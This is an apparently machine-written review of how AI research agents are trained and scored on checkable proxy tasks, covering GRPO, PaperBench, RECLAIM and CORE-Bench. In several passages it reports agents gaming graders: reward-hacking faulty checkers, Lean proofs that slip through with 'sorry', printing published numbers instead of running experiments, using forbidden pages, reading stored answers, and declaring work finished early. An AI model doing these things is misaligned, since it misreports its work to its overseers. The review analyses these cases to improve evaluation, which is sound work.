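# Checkable proxy tasks for open-ended machine learning research

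## What makes machine learning research hard to check

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that the better attempts become more likely. This works only if someone can score the attempts. Scoring takes almost no effort for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but nobody has an easy way to score a piece of machine learning research, such as a new training method and the experiments meant to show that it works. Experts who read the same work often disagree about it.

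Researchers who want to train or test AI systems on research therefore use proxy tasks, which a program or a grader can score, in place of research that neither can score well. Three kinds are in use. In replication tasks, an agent (a language model that can run code and use other tools) re-creates the results of a published paper, and a grader marks the attempt against a rubric, a list or tree of specific criteria. In prediction tasks, a model forecasts an experiment's outcome. In checkable subtasks, the agent does one piece of a research project, such as filling in a missing function or lowering a model's error, and a test or measurement gives the score.

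### Checking a proof and checking a result

Mathematics has the cleanest checks. In the programming language Lean, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and a program accepts or rejects the proof. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service where a typical check takes well under a second. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports averages of 0.16 and 0.18 seconds per proof for two systems over 10,000 proofs, with 64 checks running in parallel. At that speed, a training run can check thousands of candidate proofs at every step.

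Even proofs need some care. Lean will compile a file in which "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, or in which the writer has added a convenient axiom or proved an easier theorem than the one set. Xin and colleagues built a stricter tool that rejects all of these. Even with this tool, the formal statement may not express the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, notes that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement.

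No program can check the worth of a research result. Suppose a team reports that a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) trains small language models faster. The worth of that result depends on whether anyone needed to know it, whether the team tuned the old optimiser as carefully as the new one, whether it ran enough repeats to rule out luck, and whether its runs support its conclusion. Rerunning the team's code would at most show whether the result was luck. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) recall a case from metric learning, which trains models to judge how alike two items are. Researchers had changed network layers and optimisers while introducing their own methods, so their comparisons showed misleadingly large effects, which an exact rerun would reproduce.

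More experiments would clear up some of these doubts, but they are slow. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single training run of a small language model takes about 45 hours on a current graphics processor (GPU). Human judgement is slow as well. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that grading one attempt at replicating a paper can take an expert tens of hours.

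Peer review is noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Using these decisions as a training score would reward luck to a fair extent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls a reward for the broad goal of research "hard, if not impossible, to define".

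### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on raw text. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer. With a verifiable reward, a program instead compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the generated code against unit tests (small programs that each confirm one expected behaviour), and returns 1 or 0. Checking a multiple-choice answer, an example in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is among the simplest cases.

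A verifiable reward can be a number as well as a yes or no. Lin and colleagues count the measured gain from an experiment as one, meaning the drop in a model's error relative to a reference set-up. So verifiable rewards can be used for part of machine learning research, though each score requires one training run.

The usual way of turning rewards into training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should expect to do. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another:

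1. The policy (the model in training) makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt: **advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**.
4. The update makes every token (word fragment) of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule restrains the size of each update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

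Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, and only the first and last are correct. An accurate checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get normalized scores of +1 and the failures get −1. If the checker wrongly passes the second attempt, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

| Attempt | Truly correct? | Reward, accurate checker | Advantage | Reward, one false pass | Advantage |
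|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | No | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | No | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

The failure that training should have discouraged now gets the same push as the two real successes, and those successes get a weaker push than before. GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi observe, amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The opposite mistake does similar damage: if the checker wrongly fails the first attempt and leaves the rest alone, that correct attempt drops from +1 to −0.58. (The numbers assume a standard deviation that divides by four. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention; dividing by three gives ±0.87 with the accurate checker and +0.50 for the false pass. The signs stay the same.)

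Dividing by the standard deviation also increases advantages on questions where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If only one of 64 attempts passes, the formula gives it an advantage of about +7.9. On a hard research task, that pass may be the breakthrough the trainer wanted, or it may be a grading error, in which case training most strongly reinforces an attempt that should have failed. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

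Researchers disagree about how much checking errors matter in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the position in its title, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes earlier findings of robustness to training labels that were supposedly wrong but in fact right. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and think the kind of error the checker makes explains most of the conflict. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or wreck training, sometimes even when they start out rare. Their explanation seems the better one, and it means that an error rate alone is a poor guide to whether a research grader is safe to train against.

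### Replication and reproduction

Replication means re-creating a paper's results from its text, without the authors' code. Reproduction means obtaining results by running existing code. Raff and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, following the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but they also count work with new data as replication.

Usage elsewhere is inconsistent. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes an author who reserves "replicability" for regenerating results from the authors' own code and data, the reverse of the usage here. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS programme, reserves "replicable" for work on different data and calls a reimplementation on the same data "robust". According to *Stability is Stable* (2023), the ACM changed its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to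 bring them closer to those of the US National Academies. Because usage varies, the materials an agent received are a more reliable guide to its task than the benchmark's name.

Machine learning papers can be hard to reproduce even when their code and data are available. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproduced. Missing software versions or different hardware can be enough to make an attempt fail. Reproductions are easy to grade, though. In CORE-Bench's reproduction benchmark, an agent runs a paper's code and answers questions about the output, and the grader compares its answers with those from three manual runs.

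Replication adds guesswork because a paper is a compressed account of the work behind it, as Falck and colleagues stress, and whoever replicates it has to infer what was left out. Two competent attempts can differ in their details, so graders use rubrics instead of comparing each attempt with a single correct answer. In PaperBench, the agent replicates a paper by writing its own code, and the graders then run this code on a fresh machine, a step that Starace and colleagues call reproduction. Some benchmarks also go beyond a paper's original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes one, ReplicatorBench, in which the agent must find new data and judge whether the original claim meets criteria set in advance.

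### The stages of a research project

In the optimiser example, a team first decides whether a faster optimiser is worth looking for, and for which models. It then designs the study, choosing the models, the rival methods and the measurements that would count as an answer. The team implements the optimiser in code and runs the experiments, watching for crashes and wasted computing time. It interprets the results, asking whether a gain of two per cent is real and what else might explain it. Finally, it decides what to do next, such as running a larger test, forming a new hypothesis or dropping the idea. Real projects repeat these steps many times.

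| Stage | Replicating a paper | Predicting an outcome | Checkable subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No; the paper supplies it | No | No; the task supplies it |
| Designing | In part; the agent fills gaps | No, though forecasts can inform a design | Sometimes the method, not the yardstick |
| Implementing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running | Usually | No | Usually |
| Interpreting | In part; the paper already states a conclusion | No; the result is the answer | Little, beyond reading test results or scores |
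| Deciding what to do next | Only within the attempt | In part; forecasts can rank candidate experiments | Only in pursuit of the given score |

The entries describe typical tasks, and tasks within each column vary a good deal. Falck and colleagues arrange existing replication benchmarks by how much of the original work the agent receives. At one end, the agent gets a finished reproduction and only has to score it. Other benchmarks provide the authors' code to run, or most of an implementation with parts masked out, which unit tests can often grade. At the other end, the agent gets only the paper. As the agent receives less, grading becomes harder and the task comes closer to real replication.

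Unlike the other tasks, prediction doesn't require the model to build or run anything. But a researcher with ten ideas and money for two experiments makes the same kind of forecast, and Lin and colleagues regard deciding what to try as a remaining bottleneck for research agents.

The top row of the table has little in any column. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about tasks with a fixed score, arguing that an agent cannot arrive at a good set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by optimising a metric. Nor does it learn from a metric to recognise that an approach has failed and that it should start over.

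### Accuracy and coverage

Two easily confused questions apply to every proxy task: whether the check passes good attempts and fails bad ones, and whether the task covers research well enough that success on it indicates research ability. Unit tests for a single function may be almost free of error, but passing them is little evidence of research ability. Having a language model grade a whole paper covers far more of what matters, though the grades may be inaccurate.

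The second question concerns construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Its aspects include content validity (whether the tasks represent all the important parts of that ability), predictive validity (whether scores predict later performance), and ecological validity (relevance to real settings). For the paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

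Making a check more accurate can narrow what a task covers. Siegel and colleagues kept 90 of 5,090 published code packages. They required, among other things, that the code run in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command and give nearly the same result each time. These requirements are sensible for reliable grading, but they also exclude long, unstable and badly organised projects. The researchers acknowledge that not all real papers would qualify.

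A checker's accuracy depends on what the designer chooses to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Passing that answer is an error if the designer cares about valid reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about the answer. Most of the difficulty in checking research is in choosing what to reward.

Each question needs different evidence. A benchmark score shows how well an agent does the proxy task, to the extent that the grader is correct, but does not show whether the task resembles research. Forecasting studies can show whether a model predicts results better than chance or better than people do, provided those results were not in its training data. Training experiments can show whether practice on a proxy improves performance elsewhere, but only if the later test differs from the practice and does not depend on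 the same fallible grader.

Audits of graders test accuracy directly, but usually on a fixed set of attempts, and the attempts change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Expert review of complete projects comes closest to testing coverage, because the agent has to go through most of the stages itself. However, such review is slow and hard to make impartial. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, and their reviewers, who had written the original studies, knew that an AI had produced the work.

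## Benchmarks that grade paper replication against a rubric

PaperBench, the replication benchmark OpenAI released in April 2025, breaks each paper into small criteria, usually hundreds, that an attempt either passes or fails. Several later projects have built on it or followed its design.

### How PaperBench grades an attempt

Starace and colleagues chose from the oral and spotlight papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They excluded pure theory papers and any paper that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. A paper also had to contain enough detail for someone to replicate it from the text. They approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write a rubric for their own paper.

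An attempt at one of these 20 papers goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the paper, an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities, and a machine with one GPU. It may browse the web, apart from a list of forbidden pages that includes the authors' own code.
2. The agent writes all the code itself, along with a script that runs every experiment from start to finish. OpenAI allowed 12 hours for this in its main tests. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter.
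3. The benchmark's software copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there. This helps to separate real output from numbers that the agent typed into a file during its attempt.
4. A judge (a language model, since experts would take too long) marks each criterion as a pass or a fail.
5. The software combines these marks into a replication score for the paper. The headline figure is the average over all 20 papers.

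The rubric is a tree. Its root is the whole task of reproducing the paper's core contributions, and each contribution has a branch. The rubric writers split the branches until they thought an expert could check each end point, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. One leaf, for example, requires that a network sort its rewards into 32 bins as the paper describes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves. Every leaf and branch is weighted by its importance relative to its neighbours, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

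There are three types of leaf. The last column below adds up the counts from the 20 rubrics.

| Type of leaf | Condition for a pass | Evidence the judge sees, besides documentation and the run script | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | A particular experiment ran when the script ran | Source code and the log of the run | 4,076 |
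| Result match | The output shows a particular finding from the paper | The log and the output files | 566 |

One of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget. A code leaf in its rubric requires code that generates predictions on a specific test set. An execution leaf requires that the evaluation ran on every configuration and recorded the scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show that the forecasts get worse when one part of the method is removed.

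Only about 7% of the leaves concern results, but their share of the score depends on how they are weighted and on the fact that each paper counts equally, however many leaves it has. One paper on networks that solve differential equations has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of the total, but makes up only a twentieth of the average.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that result leaves would be enough in principle, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other two types so that agents would get credit for partial progress. Partial credit also helps with training, because GRPO would have nothing to learn from if every attempt scored zero. Code leaves alone would also be enough if a judge could tell whether a program was correct by reading it, but the researchers consider this infeasible.

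Partial credit makes the score harder to interpret. Take the invented paper about a new optimiser, and suppose its rubric has just three leaves. The code leaf has a weight of 2, and the execution and result leaves have a weight of 1 each. An agent implements the optimiser correctly and runs the comparison, but the new optimiser turns out no faster than the old one. Its score is:

**(2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 75%**

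The agent gets 75% without replicating any result. If this branch had a weight of 3 in a larger rubric, and the agent never attempted the only other branch, which had a weight of 1, the root score would be (3 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 56%. A replication score is therefore not the share of a paper's findings that an agent reproduced.

The score also depends on the choice of weights. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the same optimiser submission would get 50%. Starace and colleagues say that many other versions of their rubrics would be no less valid.

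The clean rerun may also leave a gap, because the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result leaf. A program that just printed the published numbers could in principle pass, and catching it would depend on the code leaves. The researchers tried to write criteria to prevent such errors but say they cannot rule out loopholes.

### The scores of 2025

OpenAI tested six models, with three attempts at each paper. It used two scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model and run its tools. The first let the model end its attempt at any time. The second removed this option and told the model to take one step at a time. All six models are now well out of date.

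| Model | Could stop early | Had to use the full time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Every model except Claude often stopped early, declaring that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Preventing this nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's, so o1 overtook Claude. The agents' scripts ran on the fresh machine for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that few of them ran the papers' experiments at close to full scale.

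For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a machine learning PhD. They worked part-time on four papers and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Three people attempted each paper independently. After a week, OpenAI graded the attempts and continued only the best one for each paper. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, the average score was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

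o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then improved very little, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could produce code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve its submission over a longer period.

The gap between 41.4% and 26.6% is only a rough measure of how far o1 was behind. It comes from three papers, and the human figure takes the best of three attempts, while OpenAI plotted o1's progress as an average over repeated runs. The participants also worked on the papers they felt most confident about. A full replication takes at least several days and the participants ran out of time, so an expert could score higher than 41.4%. But 100% may not be a realistic target. The researchers don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

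### Grading the code without running it

At 2025 prices, o1's 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and grading added about $66 per paper. Starace and colleagues therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the rubric's code leaves and nobody reruns the submission. Agents don't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. The researchers expected attempts to take half as long.

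The optimiser submission would score 100% on this variant because its one code leaf passes. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same type of scaffold.

The two scores are only weakly related. For o1, their correlation was 0.48, so differences in the code score account for about 23% of the variation in the full score. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.76 if each of the 20 papers supplied one data point.

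The Code-Dev and full scores should agree to some extent automatically, because the full score includes the code leaves. Their correlation is still low, which suggests that reading code is a poor way to judge whether an experiment will run and give the expected result. Experiments are the most expensive part of a research proxy to check, but they may also contain most of the information, which would be lost by leaving them out to save money. The correlation was measured on a single model, however, so it doesn't settle whether Code-Dev can rank different models correctly. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

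Newer models do much better on the code-only variant. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), published in February by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists these scores:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1% |

Moonshot ran the Claude and GPT models itself. These scores probably understate what current agents can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Falck and colleagues used as baselines for their own agent.

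Code scores are only a rough guide to full scores. For o1, Starace and colleagues fitted a line in which the full score equals 0.45 times the code score plus 5 percentage points. By that formula, Claude Opus 4.5 would get about 38% on the full benchmark, but this is little more than a guess because the line describes one older model and fits even that model loosely. A newer model might be better at debugging its experiments as well as at writing them, and its full score would then be higher than the line predicts.

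Part of the rise since o1 may also come from better scaffolds. PaperBench users choose their own scaffold, and the choice can matter as much as the model. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports the best of three attempts on five of the papers. On Code-Dev, o3-mini scored 17.9% with OpenAI's basic scaffold and a one-hour limit, and 42.3% with PaperCoder, a scaffold designed to turn papers into code.

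That study mainly tested a library of code drawn from related papers, which an agent can consult while it works. The library raised PaperCoder's score with o3-mini from 42.3% to 53.2%. The benefit varied widely between papers. With the basic scaffold, o3-mini gained 24 points on one paper and lost a fraction of a point on another. The researchers also found that code that a language model had tidied up, but not checked for relevance, could mislead the agents.

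*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* used only five papers and the code-only variant because the full benchmark was too expensive and its scores varied too much. Other research groups on small budgets presumably face the same choice. The paper's claim about better replication therefore rests on a measure that doesn't check whether any findings were reproduced. The gain of 10.9 points is evidence that the agents wrote code closer to what the rubrics required. It is unknown whether they would also have reproduced more findings, and the weak correlation between o1's code-only and full-benchmark scores gives little reason to assume so.

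### The cost of writing rubrics

Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, and their colleagues reviewed it. One of the original paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several rounds. Each rubric took multiple weeks and many tens of hours of labour. Starace and colleagues had trouble training other people to write rubrics of the same quality. The o1 model was good at summarising papers, but neither it nor other leading models of the time produced a reliable rubric, even after a lot of work on the prompts.

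Writing rubrics for a test takes a lot of work, but it only has to be done once. Training needs many more tasks, because a model that practises on the same 20 papers may learn those papers rather than how to replicate research. At 50 hours each, rubrics for 100 papers would take an expert 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Authors would also have to cooperate, and fewer than half of those OpenAI approached took part.

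Grading adds to the cost. At $66 per attempt, judging one group of 64 attempts at a paper, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would cost more than $4,200. Smaller groups and cheaper models would reduce this, and an experimental version of OpenAI's judge cut grading costs about tenfold in early tests. But cheaper grading would not reduce the hours people spend writing rubrics. To reduce those hours, trainers need either a model that can write rubrics or a task simple enough to grade without a rubric.

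Starace and colleagues suggested that a more reliable judge might not need a paper to be split into such fine criteria. A good enough judge could work from a short rubric, which would take less time to write, though the trainer would then depend more heavily on the judge.

### Automatic rubrics and single claims

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to reduce the human labour. Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of training tasks in which one language model hides one of a paper's figures and another writes the rubric for recreating it. They name AutoReproduce and Paper2Code as the closest projects to their own, because both work from the paper and use a judge that people have calibrated. The same general design has spread to physics and computational materials science.

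Automatic rubrics are much easier to produce in large numbers, but they lose the safeguard of author review. In PaperBench, a paper's author could point out that a draft rubric misdescribed the method or left out an important result. If a model misreads a paper when writing its rubric, the rubric will contain the error, and a judge that follows the rubric will mark correct attempts as wrong.

*MLReplicate* (2026) converts outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into standardized specifications that record each paper's hypotheses, experimental design and evaluation criteria. It combines automatic grading with evaluation by human experts so that the results don't depend too heavily on a language model's judgement. The standard format is meant to let researchers compare very different agents, such as a fixed sequence of steps, a team of cooperating agents or a search through many alternative programs.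 Expert evaluation makes such a benchmark more trustworthy as a test, but it is too expensive to use for every attempt in a training run.

*RECLAIM* (September 2026) gives no partial credit. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent a paper and one central result to reproduce within a stated tolerance. The agent receives no prepared environment, so it has to plan the work, install the software, fix what breaks and manage its own GPUs. The optimiser submission, whose code works but doesn't reproduce the speed-up, would fail this test, although it scored 75% on the PaperBench-style rubric and 100% on the code leaf alone.

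Checking a single number takes much less work than grading a tree of several hundred criteria, and a pass is easier to interpret. But when the result is used as a training reward, an agent that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that did nothing. The result also depends on how close the number has to be. Suppose a paper reports 82% accuracy for a new method and 80% for the old one. If the grader accepts anything within three points of 82%, an attempt in which the new method does no better than the old one will pass. If the grader allows a difference of only a tenth of a point, a competent replication may fail because of random variation between training runs.

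*RECLAIM* also addresses the problem of papers going stale. The authors' code is online for almost all of the PaperBench papers, and future models may have seen it in training, however strictly the benchmark blocks access during the test. (OpenAI disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden pages, after building a monitor to search the agents' logs.) Its developers can rebuild the *RECLAIM* benchmark every year from new conference papers, because an agent reads and screens the candidates and people audit only the ones it selects. They sort the papers by what the authors released, and one group has no released code, which lowers the risk that a model has already seen a working solution.

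Falck and colleagues describe VERITAS, a project that extracts the claims from a paper and judges each one against evidence from experiments that an agent has run. It covers 65 papers from computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics. For many papers, claims seem a better unit to grade than exact numbers, because a claim such as "the new optimiser is faster" can hold up in a smaller experiment where none of the original numbers would match. But deciding whether the evidence supports a claim takes judgement, so this approach needs a reliable judge, a need that *RECLAIM* mostly avoids.

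### What the agent knows from the start

However the grading works, the agent gets its question and method from the paper, along with the authors' report that the method worked. For PaperBench, conference reviewers had already selected the papers as among the best of the year. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent could find a question worth asking or tell a promising idea from a poor one.

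Knowing that the method worked also makes the rest of the task easier. If an agent implements the new optimiser and sees no improvement, it can infer that its code probably has a bug and keep debugging until the improvement appears. A researcher who invents an optimiser and sees no improvement doesn't know whether the code has a bug or the idea is wrong, and deciding when to stop debugging is one of the harder parts of the job.

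Falck and colleagues argue that filling in what a paper leaves out requires much the same exploration as open-ended research. The argument has some merit, but it applies to some benchmarks more than others. PaperBench excluded papers that lacked detail, and the remaining papers' authors then helped resolve many of the ambiguities in an addendum. This makes the grading fairer but removes some of the guesswork that would have made the task resemble research.

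PaperBench leaves out papers whose experiments need several machines, which excludes most experiments on training large language models from scratch. It also leaves out studies with human participants and research on closed models.

Replication benchmarks reward agreement with the paper, even when the paper is wrong. None of PaperBench's three types of leaf gives credit for discovering that a published effect isn't real. An agent that copied one of the unfair comparisons in Raff and colleagues' metric-learning example would match the published result and pass. An agent that gave the old method the same improvements as the new one, and found that most of the difference disappeared, would have done better science but could lose marks because its result didn't match the paper's.

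## Research subtasks checked by tests and scores

Benchmark designers can use a paper's published code to check a smaller task than replicating the whole paper. They delete a function from the code, an agent writes a replacement, and a program checks whether the replacement gives the same results as the original. Other designers give the agent a measurable goal that doesn't come from a paper, such as lowering a model's error on data it hasn't seen. A program can grade both kinds of task, so nobody has to write a rubric.

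### Turning a paper's code into a task

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, built 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. For each paper they did roughly the following:

1. They chose a 2024 paper with public code and set up the software it needed.
2. They found the code for a central algorithm and moved it into a function of its own.
3. They removed all randomness, so that the same input would always give the same output.
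4. They recorded the original function's output on ten test cases.
5. They deleted the function's contents, leaving its name and a description of its inputs and outputs.

The agent receives this empty function along with the paper, the works it cites and the rest of the code. Its version passes if all ten outputs match.

Preparation took about 12 hours per paper, or a little over four hours per task, compared with many tens of hours for one PaperBench rubric. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure for the 28 tasks in *LMR-BENCH*, with about three test cases each, but still found it hard to make more because the work requires PhD-level expertise.

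A designer could treat the invented optimiser paper the same way, by deleting the function that computes each weight update. Comparing the agent's updates with the original ones would take seconds because it doesn't require training a model. But the test wouldn't show whether the optimiser is faster than other optimisers.

### A missing loss function

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) uses a paper's experiments as the tests. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, draws on four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. The agent fills in missing functions, runs the experiments with a given command, and reports the results. Kim and colleagues remove all numerical results from the paper so the agent can't copy them.

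One task comes from a paper on training image classifiers to look at the right part of a picture. An attribution method gives every pixel a score for its influence on the classifier's answer. The paper compares several loss functions (quantities that training tries to make small) that discourage the classifier from relying on the background. The missing function computes one of these, the RRR loss:

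**loss = sum over all pixels of (1 − M) × A²**

M is 1 inside the box that marks the object and 0 outside it, and A is the pixel's normalized attribution. Suppose an image has three pixels, one inside the box with an attribution of 0.9 and two outside with attributions of 0.5 and 0.1. The pixel inside adds nothing to the loss, so the loss is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26.

An agent running on GPT-4o listed the files, found the formula in the paper and wrote the function in a few lines. Its first run crashed because the mask M was on the CPU and the attributions were on the GPU. The agent added a line to move the mask, reran the experiments and submitted three results, one for each attribution method. The results measure how well the attributions overlap with the boxes, and the first was about 0.0009.

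An attempt passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. For a value near 0.0009, that margin is about 0.00005. Kim and colleagues don't say whether this attempt passed. The agent normalized by dividing by the largest attribution, and if the original code normalizes differently, the agent's results could easily fall outside the margin.

The classifier in this test trained only once on ten images, and in the first experiment it missed all 156 objects it should have recognised in the validation images. The results therefore can't show whether the RRR loss is a good idea, but they can be used to check the agent's code, because they match the original results only if the code does the same calculation. Kim and colleagues shorten slow experiments in this way to save time, and the tests seem to lose little accuracy. In a check on 92 attempts, about 96% of those that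 passed the short tests also passed the full ones.

### Running code with nothing missing

CORE-Bench, the reproduction benchmark by Siegel and colleagues, has 270 tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the original code, the data and a README file, so it has to install the software and work out which scripts to run.

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues' agent scored 60% on the easiest level. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested newer models on the hardest level with the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, and recorded 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and several others had scored 97.4%, missing one task each.

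Scaffolds account for some of this rise. On the corrected version, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5, which had scored 26.7% in 2025, scored 84.6% with Codex CLI, although the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark.

Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of strong agents and found 15 errors among the original 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and questions that nobody could solve. In another 20 tasks, an agent could find the answer without running the code, for example by reading a value already stored in a file. So even a grader that only compares answers can reward the wrong behaviour, and its designers may not find out until agents improve enough to stop failing much earlier in the task.

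High scores carried over to 19 new tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, where all 12 agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested scored at least 84%. This is good evidence that agents can run research code from unfamiliar fields, but weaker evidence about the messy projects that CORE-Bench's selection rules exclude.

The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. In repeated runs with five models, they passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A researcher who couldn't tell a sound result from a mistake would have trouble deciding what to do next, but CORE-Bench's accuracy score doesn't measure this ability.

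### Hiding more of the code

In 2025, agents did much worse when they had to write a missing function. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 39% of the tasks when it could search the paper and the code, and 7% when it saw only the description of the algorithm and the empty function.

Xiang and colleagues also asked each model to mark the steps of its reasoning in comments, and compared these steps with those in the original code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.79 out of 1 on this measure, about twice its pass rate. The researchers conclude that models understand an algorithm better than they implement it. But the models were given a description of the algorithm, so some of the 0.79 may come from paraphrasing it. There is firmer evidence that models had trouble finding the right existing code. Claude used only 9% of the functions from other files that the original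 solution relied on when it had no tools, compared with 64% when it had them.

In Yan and colleagues' benchmark, the best models, including GPT-4.1, passed the tests on 12 of the 28 tasks. Human annotators called nine of GPT-4.1's functions completely correct, while a language-model judge accepted two. Three test cases may be too few to catch every error, which would explain some of the gap between 12 and nine. Yan and colleagues found that the judge marked down correct code that differed from the reference solution, which probably explains its low count.

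Kim and colleagues varied the number of missing functions from one to five, using the same four papers. The third column below shows the square of each model's pass rate for one function, which is the expected pass rate for two functions if success on each were independent.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing, if independent | Two missing, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
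| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

Every model did a little worse than multiplication predicts, but the last column has only 94 tasks, so chance could explain most of the differences. With five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing.

The choice of papers may exaggerate the decline. The paper on image classifiers supplies 33 of the 85 functions, but it accounts for 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five, because papers with more functions offer many more combinations. If this paper is harder than the others, scores would fall as the sets grow even if having more functions missing did not make the task harder.

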